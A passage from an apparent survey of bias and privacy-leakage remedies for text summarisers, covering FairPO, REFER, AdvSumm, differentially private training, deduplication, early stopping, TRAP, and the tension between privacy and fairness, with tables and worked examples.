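| Strength of the shift (ε) | ROUGE-1 | Emotional-word score |
|---|---|---|
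| 0 | 44.81 | 3.26 |
| 0.001 | 44.38 | 2.75 |
| 0.01 | 41.07 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 14.52 | 0.45 |

The developers describe ε as a setting that trades quality for less bias, and chose 0.01. The last row shows a problem with the measure, because a summariser with a ROUGE-1 of 14.52 is close to useless, yet it gets the best framing score. The score is a total rather than an average, so a shorter summary tends to score lower even if its wording is just as slanted. Without the lengths of the summaries, it is impossible to tell how much of the fall from 3.26 to 0.84 comes from calmer language.

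Emotional wording is also only a rough guide to political slant. A vivid report of a rescue scores high without favouring any party, and a summary that leaves out one side's argument scores low if its wording is dry. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the dictionary ignores context. These results are therefore weaker evidence than the nationality results, where each error contradicts a fact in the biography.

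### Training a model to prefer fairer summaries

Researchers working on summaries of many people's opinions have recently used mostly large decoder-only models. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* proposes FairPO, which trains such a model on pairs of summaries, one fairer than the other. To make a pair, the model first summarises a set of documents, such as reviews of a product, and a program identifies the opinions that the summary most over-represents and most under-represents. The model then writes two more summaries from reduced versions of the set. For one, the program removes a tenth of the documents, all expressing the over-represented opinion, and for the other it removes the same number expressing the under-represented opinion. The fairest of the three summaries becomes the preferred one and the least fair becomes the rejected one.

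Fairness here means that documents on each side are equally likely to be covered. An entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another, estimates the probability $p(d,S)$ that summary *S* covers document *d*. If $\bar{p}$ is the average over all the documents and there are *K* kinds of opinion, the unfairness of one summary is

$$EC = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\,\text{average of } p(d,S)-\bar{p} \text{ over documents of kind } k\,\right|$$

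Suppose a product has four positive reviews with average coverage of 0.30 and four negative reviews with average coverage of 0.20. The overall average is 0.25, each group's average differs from it by 0.05, and so *EC* is 0.05. A second measure, *CP*, averages the differences over the whole collection before taking absolute values. If a model favours positive reviews for half the products and negative ones for the other half, the differences cancel and *CP* is zero, even though every summary is unfair.

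Training makes the preferred summary more probable and the rejected one less so, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). FairPO adds a weight to each summary, so that those which correct a persistent imbalance count for more. For an opinion *k*, the weight of a preferred summary is

$$w_k = \frac{2}{1+(O_k/U_k)^{C_k/\tau}}$$

where $O_k$ and $U_k$ measure how strongly recent summaries have over- and under-represented the opinion, $C_k$ is positive if this summary gives it more than its share, and τ controls how sharply the weights vary. If under-representation has been twice as strong as over-representation, and $C_k/\tau$ is 1, the weight is 2 / (1 + 0.5), or 1.33. For a summary that neglects the opinion by the same amount, it is 2 / (1 + 2), or 0.67.

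The researchers trained three models with LoRA on product reviews and two sets of political tweets, using 1,000 examples from each dataset. The table gives *EC* followed by *CP*, averaged over the datasets, apparently in hundredths.

| Model | Before | Fairness prompt | Ordinary DPO | FairPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.14 / 1.30 | 4.80 / 0.79 | 4.72 / 0.94 | 4.53 / 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.12 / 1.57 | 4.68 / 0.88 | 4.39 / 1.03 | 4.04 / 0.43 |
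| Gemma 2 9B | 5.11 / 1.35 | 4.78 / 0.65 | 4.46 / 0.62 | 4.15 / 0.46 |

FairPO reduced unfairness across the collection by 62% to 73%, but unfairness within single summaries by only 12% to 21%. A shop that publishes summaries for thousands of products would favour one kind of review less consistently, but someone reading one product's summary would notice little difference.

These scores may also overstate the improvement, because the researchers used *EC* both to select the training pairs and to measure the results. The human evaluation is a useful check, but crowd workers compared only 30 pairs of review summaries. They judged FairPO's summary fairer in 18 pairs and ordinary DPO's fairer in 9. The researchers report this difference as statistically significant, but in a simple sign test on the 27 decided pairs, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 12% of the time.

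FairPO's clearest advantage is that it preserved summary quality. A language model acting as judge rated its summaries slightly better than the original summaries in fluency, relevance and factual accuracy. The fairness prompt made summaries worse, especially with Gemma, where the judge preferred the original summary on accuracy far more often than the prompted one (a difference of 51 percentage points).

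### Asking the model to count opinions first

Prompts suit users who cannot retrain a model. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) drew on the finding from psychology that people reason better about frequencies, such as "4 out of 8 reviews", than about abstract probabilities. They prompted the model to work out how many of the texts take each side and then write a summary that reflects those numbers. They combined this prompt with other instructions, such as thinking step by step or acting as an unbiased person.

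They tested five models on sets of 8 product reviews or 30 political tweets. The table gives the gap between each side's share of the texts and its share of the summary, where a gap of zero would be fair. It shows results first for a plain step-by-step prompt and then with counting added.

| Model and texts | Evenly split | 75% positive or Democratic | 75% negative or Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
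| GPT-3.5, reviews | 0.35 → 0.30 | 0.16 → 0.13 | 0.54 → 0.51 |
| Llama 3 70B, reviews | 0.29 → 0.30 | 0.13 → 0.12 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Llama 3 8B, reviews | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.41 → 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, tweets | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.61 |
| Llama 3 70B, tweets | 0.39 → 0.35 | 0.14 → 0.11 | 0.62 → 0.57 |

Counting helped GPT-3.5 with reviews but not tweets, and the larger Llama with tweets but not reviews. It made the smaller Llama perform worse. In a published example, the smaller Llama skipped the counting and wrote that the product had mixed reviews, while the larger one began, "Out of 8 reviews, 4 are positive and 4 are negative." *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) likewise notes that smaller models may struggle to extract the numbers reliably. Giving the models the true counts worked best, but users seldom have them.

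Even the improved gaps are large. If the larger Llama's errors on tweets all ran in the same direction, its summaries were 87% to 89% pro-Democratic before counting and 82% to 86% after, whether Democrats had written a quarter, half or three quarters of the tweets.

By a different measure, based on the wording of the summaries, two thirds of this model's tweet summaries were unfair under nearly every prompt, which is exactly the share of inputs with a 75/25 split. Almost none of the summaries of evenly split inputs were unfair. Summaries that always gave both sides equal space would produce this result. Both measures show that the summaries barely followed the mix of opinions in the tweets, but they give contradictory results on whether the summaries leaned towards the Democrats.

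A summary scores no higher on either measure for stating the numbers. But a reader who learns that 6 of 8 reviewers disliked a product knows the balance of opinion, even if the rest of the summary gives both sides equal space. Such counts may be the prompt's most practical benefit, provided the model counts correctly.

Prompts have been just as unpredictable for news summaries. Huang and colleagues' 2026 study of multi-news summaries tried a fairness instruction, a fair persona, step-by-step guidance and a list of the publishers' political leanings. It also had the largest model in each family pick the fairest of several summaries. The prompts' effects depended heavily on the model, and no method brought the summaries' sentiment towards people and organisations closer to that of the articles. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so any association the model has learned remains for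 the next user.

### Remedies tested on more than one kind of bias

AdvSumm is the only one of these remedies tested on encoder-decoder summarisers for two kinds of bias, and only the nationality result is convincing. Gupta and colleagues say it could also target gender associations but did not test this. Steen and Markert's rewritten news articles would allow such a test, including whether AdvSumm reduces the number of men who appear in summaries but not in the source articles.

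FairPO and REFER cover both product reviews and politics, but in each domain they address the same fault, the uneven space that summaries give to different opinions. FairPO also addresses fairness within one domain at a time, so a model trained on reviews may be no fairer with tweets.

Jin and colleagues covered the widest range of biases (hate speech, dialect and gender) and also tried to reduce several in one model. Combining Gab posts with toxic tweets reduced both hate-speech and dialect bias in the later classifiers. When they replaced the Gab posts with Stormfront posts, one method scored 12.29 on the hate-speech measure, about the same as debiasing on Stormfront alone, and the other scored 21.25, slightly worse than no debiasing. Adding gender as a third bias made training unstable, and with one combination of methods the pronoun classifier failed in five of six runs.

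## Reducing privacy leakage and what it costs

A hospital can test its summariser for privacy leakage by attacking it, but the test can reveal only the leaks that current attacks expose, and future attacks may expose more. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on leakage that holds against every attack, including future ones.

### What differential privacy promises

The definition compares two training runs. Let *D* be the training data and *D′* the same data with one example added or removed. Training involves chance, so either dataset could produce many different models. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models,

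$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Differential privacy requires that no training result be much more likely with a given example in the training data than without it, so the finished model reveals little about whether the example was there. Epsilon (ε) sets how much more likely a result may be, and a smaller value means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for this guarantee to fail, preferably less than one divided by the number of training examples.

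Epsilon also limits what an attacker can learn. If we ignore δ, an attacker who sees the model can multiply their odds that a document was in the training data by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Suppose the insurer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's report was in the dataset. With ε = 2 the factor is 7.4, so the insurer can become at most 88% sure. With ε = 8 the factor is 2,981 and the limit is 99.97%.

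For the same reason, an attack's true-positive rate cannot exceed $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-positive rate, plus δ. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the cap is about 0.7% for ε = 2 and 2% for ε = 3. For ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. A model with ε = 8 may still resist real attacks well, but the evidence for that comes from testing, not from the proof.

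### One step of private training

Ordinary training computes a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. An unusual document can have a very large gradient and pull the weights a long way, leaving a trace that an attacker can find. The standard private method, from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), limits each document's pull and hides the rest under random noise. Each step goes as follows:

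1. Draw a random batch of *B* examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example.
3. Clip the gradients, shrinking any that is longer than a limit *C* to length *C*.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise, and divide by *B*.
5. Move the weights a small distance against the result.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert g_i\rVert / C)} \qquad\qquad \tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

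where σ sets the amount of noise. Suppose a model has two weights, the batch has two examples and *C* is 1. One example has the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, so it shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). The other has (0.3, −0.4), with length 0.5, and stays as it is. The sum is (0.9, 0.4). If the noise happens to be (−0.2, 0.3), the total is (0.7, 0.7) and the average (0.35, 0.35). The unusual example started with ten times the pull of the other and ends with twice as much.

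Every training step can leak some private information, and an accounting procedure adds up the total. The resulting ε is an upper limit on the leakage rather than a measurement of it, so better accounting can give a smaller ε for exactly the same training. In one example from Abadi and colleagues, with 10,000 steps, their method gives an ε of 1.26, while an earlier theorem gives 9.34.

The guarantee applies to a single example, so if a patient has five reports in the data, the ε for that patient can be five times as large.

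### Protecting the pre-training text

Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning examples, so anything the model memorised from the web beforehand remains unprotected. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) privately fine-tuned GPT-J, a decoder-only model, and found no significant change in how accurately it wrote about topics from its pre-training data. That is good for accuracy, but memorised personal details may well survive private fine-tuning just as easily as this knowledge does. To protect those details, developers have to make pre-training private.

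Ponomareva, Bastings and Vassilvitskii (2022), in *Training Text-to-Text Transformers with Privacy Guarantees*, made both the tokeniser and the pre-training private for the small version of T5. The tokeniser, which splits text into pieces, normally learns from exact word counts, so a rare surname could get its own token. They added noise to the counts and dropped words that fell below a threshold, which at the strictest setting removed 88.6% of the distinct words in C4. They then pre-trained the model with clipping and noise, which made training only 25% slower, and fine-tuned it in the ordinary way on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

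Ponomareva and colleagues tested memorisation by giving the model 512 tokens from C4 and checking whether it produced the next 114 exactly. The usual T5, which is trained to fill gaps in text, never did, even when trained without privacy protection. This is weak evidence about memorisation because, as they acknowledge, the test does not suit a gap-filling model. They also pre-trained versions of T5 to continue text, and these reproduced some passages.

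| Pre-training | ε | GLUE average (gap-filling version) | Repeated passages reproduced (text-continuing version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no limit | 89.4 | 2.20% |
| Private training, ordinary tokeniser | 6.06 | 87.2 | 0.00% |
| Private training and tokeniser | 6.23 | 89.3 | 0.006% |
| Private training and tokeniser | 319 | 91.0 | 0.15% |

Private training accounts for nearly all of the reduction, since the private tokeniser alone lowered the rate only to 1.44%. The GLUE averages are all within the margin of error of the ordinary model's average, so the privacy measures did little harm to performance on these tasks. But the two columns describe different models, and no single T5 in the study shows both a large fall in memorisation and no loss in task score. GLUE also requires only short answers, so it is a poor guide to summary quality.

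The largest later attempt is VaultGemma, a decoder-only model with a billion parameters. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (*VaultGemma*, 2025) pre-trained it from the start with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. When they prompted it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages, it never produced the next 50, even approximately. Every non-private Gemma model reproduced some training text. The guarantee is weaker for whole documents than for sequences, because a long document fills several sequences and some documents appear up to seven times.

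VaultGemma lost more performance to its privacy protection than the small T5 seemed to. It scored 51.8 on a test of school science questions, compared with 71.3 for Gemma 3 of the same size. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, it scored 11.2 compared with Gemma 3's 39.8. Its developers compare its overall usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

Private training harms the learning of facts most because it treats an obscure fact and a telephone number alike unless one is repeated across many more examples. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2, also decoder-only, on invented facts such as the capitals of fictional countries. With ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. The experiment was very small, and private training works better on large collections, so the thresholds for learning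 facts are probably lower in practice.

### Private fine-tuning of a summariser

Tang and colleagues tested private fine-tuning as a defence for their BART model, which summarises SAMSum conversations. They compared it with L2 regularisation, which discourages large weights by adding λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training error. L2 regularisation offers no formal privacy guarantee.

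| Defence | Strength | Attack's AUC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.658 | 37.35 |
| Private training | ε = 200 | 0.641 | 37.21 |
| Private training | ε = 100 | 0.545 | 32.32 |
| Private training | ε = 8 | 0.505 | 27.31 |
| L2 regularisation | λ = 6 | 0.593 | 34.32 |
| L2 regularisation | λ = 12 | 0.526 | 29.11 |

Private training at ε = 8 reduced the attack to guessing, but it lowered ROUGE-L by ten points, more than a quarter of the score. L2 regularisation gives almost the same trade-off. Interpolating between the reported results, private training would score about 30 at the AUC where L2 scores 29.11. At ε = 100 the formal guarantee is worthless, since its bound of $e^{100}$ is a 44-digit number, yet the attack had already lost most of its power. In this experiment, clipping and noise protected the training data by making the model fit it less closely, which simpler methods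 can also do.

The ten-point loss may be larger than necessary. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, argue that private fine-tuning often performs badly because engineers keep the small batches and low learning rate they use for ordinary fine-tuning. Private training adds noise once per batch, so each example's share of the noise is a hundred times smaller in a batch of 1,000 than in a batch of 10. Larger batches use each example more often and so need somewhat more noise for the same ε, but the noise per example is still lower. Tang and colleagues' general settings for SAMSum were a batch size of 10 and a learning rate of 0.00002, and they report no separate settings for private training.

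With better settings, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder-only GPT-2 to turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences. ROUGE-L fell from 71.4 without privacy to 66.4 at ε = 8 and 65.7 at ε = 3. In a dialogue task, people rated a related model's replies 3.26 without privacy and 3.09 at ε = 8, a difference within the margin of error. A well-tuned BART on SAMSum would probably lose more than five points, because summaries of conversations are much harder to write than restaurant descriptions and SAMSum has a third as many training examples. The exact loss will be unknown until somebody repeats the experiment with large batches.

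The same study shows how much private fine-tuning depends on pre-training. GPT-2 trained privately on the restaurant data from random weights reached a ROUGE-L of only 40.0 at ε = 8. Starting from a public pre-trained model lets the hospital protect its reports with less loss of quality, but private fine-tuning doesn't protect people whose details are in the web text used for pre-training.

More recent work suggests that word overlap misses part of the loss in quality. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on some 20,000 Wikipedia articles and used it to generate articles on recent AI topics. The share of correct claims was 37.7% without privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original GPT-J, which was not trained on the articles, scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 apparently added no reliable knowledge of these topics. The private models spread their probability over more possible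 next words, including wrong ones. A summariser's input contains the facts, so its accuracy might fall less. But BART already tends to write a plausible nationality instead of the stated one, and spreading probability over more words could make such errors more common.

Private fine-tuning can also make the generated text worse. In *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, Çano and Habernal (2025) tuned five large language models at four levels of privacy. Stronger privacy made the texts at least 77% shorter and at least 9% less grammatical.

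### Duplicates, early stopping and personal details

Removing duplicates is a less demanding way to reduce memorisation in pre-training. Ponomareva and colleagues' ordinary text-continuing T5 reproduced 2.20% of the passages that had near-copies elsewhere in C4, but only 0.03% of those that had none. It also generated 0.02% of comparable passages it had never seen, presumably because they were easy to predict, so by this test it memorised almost none of the passages that occurred only once. They also cite experiments in which removing duplicates before pre-training greatly reduced word-for-word copying, and recommend combining this with private training, whose guarantee is weakest for repeated passages.

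Removing duplicates reduces leakage less in fine-tuning, because the model is trained on every report several times anyway. Stopping training earlier limits this repetition, and it made Tang and colleagues' summariser much harder to attack.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, examined early stopping more closely, using decoder-only models. Developers usually stop training when the error on held-out examples is lowest. Memorisation kept rising until training had run about ten times as long, so stopping at the lowest error avoided much of it. The remaining memorisation was concentrated in rare, unpredictable details. In one experiment, the researchers mixed 20 examples containing random secret numbers into a set of about 2,000 ordinary ones. The model memorised the secrets more thoroughly than when it trained on those 20 examples alone. The ordinary examples kept the average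 error falling for several more epochs, so training continued and the model saw the secrets more times. Low error on held-out examples is therefore weak evidence that a model protects private data.

Developers can also delete personal details before training. Sinha and colleagues filtered some of them out of VaultGemma's data, as well as training the model privately. Deletion prevents a model from learning a telephone number that the filter finds, but a report without a name can still identify somebody by age, illness and home town. Ramesh and colleagues cite several studies in which simple anonymisation gave too little protection.

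### TRAP: penalising what only one half of the data supports

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' own remedy, called TRAP, needs no list of sensitive details. The developer splits the fine-tuning data at random into two halves and trains a reference model on one of them. The model for release then trains on the other half, with a penalty whenever it finds a token much more probable than the reference model does. For each token the training error becomes

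$$-\log p_{\text{model}} + w\,\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{p_{\text{model}}}{p_{\text{reference}}} - \tau\right)$$

where *w* is the strength of the penalty and τ is a threshold, normally zero. Suppose the model gives the next digit of a patient's telephone number a probability of 80% and the reference model gives it 10%. The logarithm of 8 is 2.08, so the penalty is 2.08*w*. A common medical phrase gets about the same probability from both models, because both halves contain it, and so attracts almost no penalty. With *w* = 1 the penalty exactly cancels the ordinary push to learn the digit, and with a larger *w* training pushes its probability back down.

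The tests used invented job applications, student essays containing real names and addresses, and clinical cases with made-up patient numbers, on models with up to 8 billion parameters. TRAP removed most of the measured memorisation with little loss in prediction. In the mixture with 20 secrets, it brought memorisation close to that of an untrained model and raised the error by only a few thousandths. Private training reached that level of memorisation only after losing most of the gains from fine-tuning. LoRA was competitive on the essays, where combining it with TRAP worked best.

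Unlike differential privacy, TRAP gives no formal privacy guarantee. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues have not tested it against an attacker who trains shadow models, the method Tang and colleagues used to attack BART. The released model also learns from only half the data, which is a serious loss for a clinic with a few thousand reports. Nor can TRAP remove what the model inherited from pre-training. Both models start from the same pre-trained weights, so TRAP treats a passage they both inherited as common knowledge and does not penalise it.

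### When privacy and fairness conflict

Clipping and noise affect some people's data more than others'. In the worked example, clipping reduced the unusual document's influence by four fifths and left the ordinary document's unchanged. If most training documents are in standard English, those in a minority dialect are more likely to have large gradients, so clipping affects them more. When there are few of them, the noise also more easily obscures the patterns they share. The model may then learn less about the people it already represented least well.

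Training without privacy protections may hurt some of the same people. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of medical imaging models in which an attack did little better than chance on average but identified some patients almost perfectly. Those patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups. Such patients would benefit most from private training, though it may also reduce the models' accuracy most for them.

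Evidence of unequal accuracy comes mainly from classification. Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, found that private fine-tuning can make it harder for a model to separate positive from negative examples about protected groups. The effect depended on the dataset's make-up as well as on ε.

In *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) tested DistilGPT2, a small decoder-only model, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. They had it complete prompts such as "The woman works as" and "The man works as", and scored how toxic the completions were. They also measured how often it assigned a higher probability to a racial or religious stereotype than to its opposite, where 50% would mean no preference.

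| DistilGPT2 | Extra toxicity for women | Stereotype preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.018 | 60.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.016 | 57.3% |
| Private, ε = 20 | 0.087 | 58.2% |
| Private, ε = 10 | 0.079 | 58.4% |
| Private, ε = 3 | 0.052 | 60.1% |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that private training amplifies bias. They attribute this to noise, which they say does the most damage to associations that are rare in the data, such as those that contradict a stereotype. The toxicity results support the conclusion but not the explanation. If noise were the cause, the gap should be widest at ε = 3, the noisiest setting, but it is narrowest there. Stereotype bias does increase with noise, but no private model is more biased than the pre-trained model. Private fine-tuning preserved inherited bias that ordinary fine-tuning partly removed. The batches contained only 16 examples,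 and Li and colleagues advise against such small batches, so better tuning might reduce both the toxicity gap and the preserved stereotype bias.

How private training would change a summariser's bias is hard to predict. It might make false nationalities rarer, as adapters did for BART, or more common, as Ramesh and colleagues' results suggest. Running the name-swap test on BART models fine-tuned with and without privacy would show the effect.

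Srivastava and colleagues reduced the amplification of gender bias by adding a copy of each training sentence with the gendered words swapped, much as Tokpo and colleagues did with biographies. However, a copy of a patient's report made this way still contains her illness and address. Unless the privacy accounting counts the report and its copy as one example, the ε for that patient doubles, which weakens her protection.
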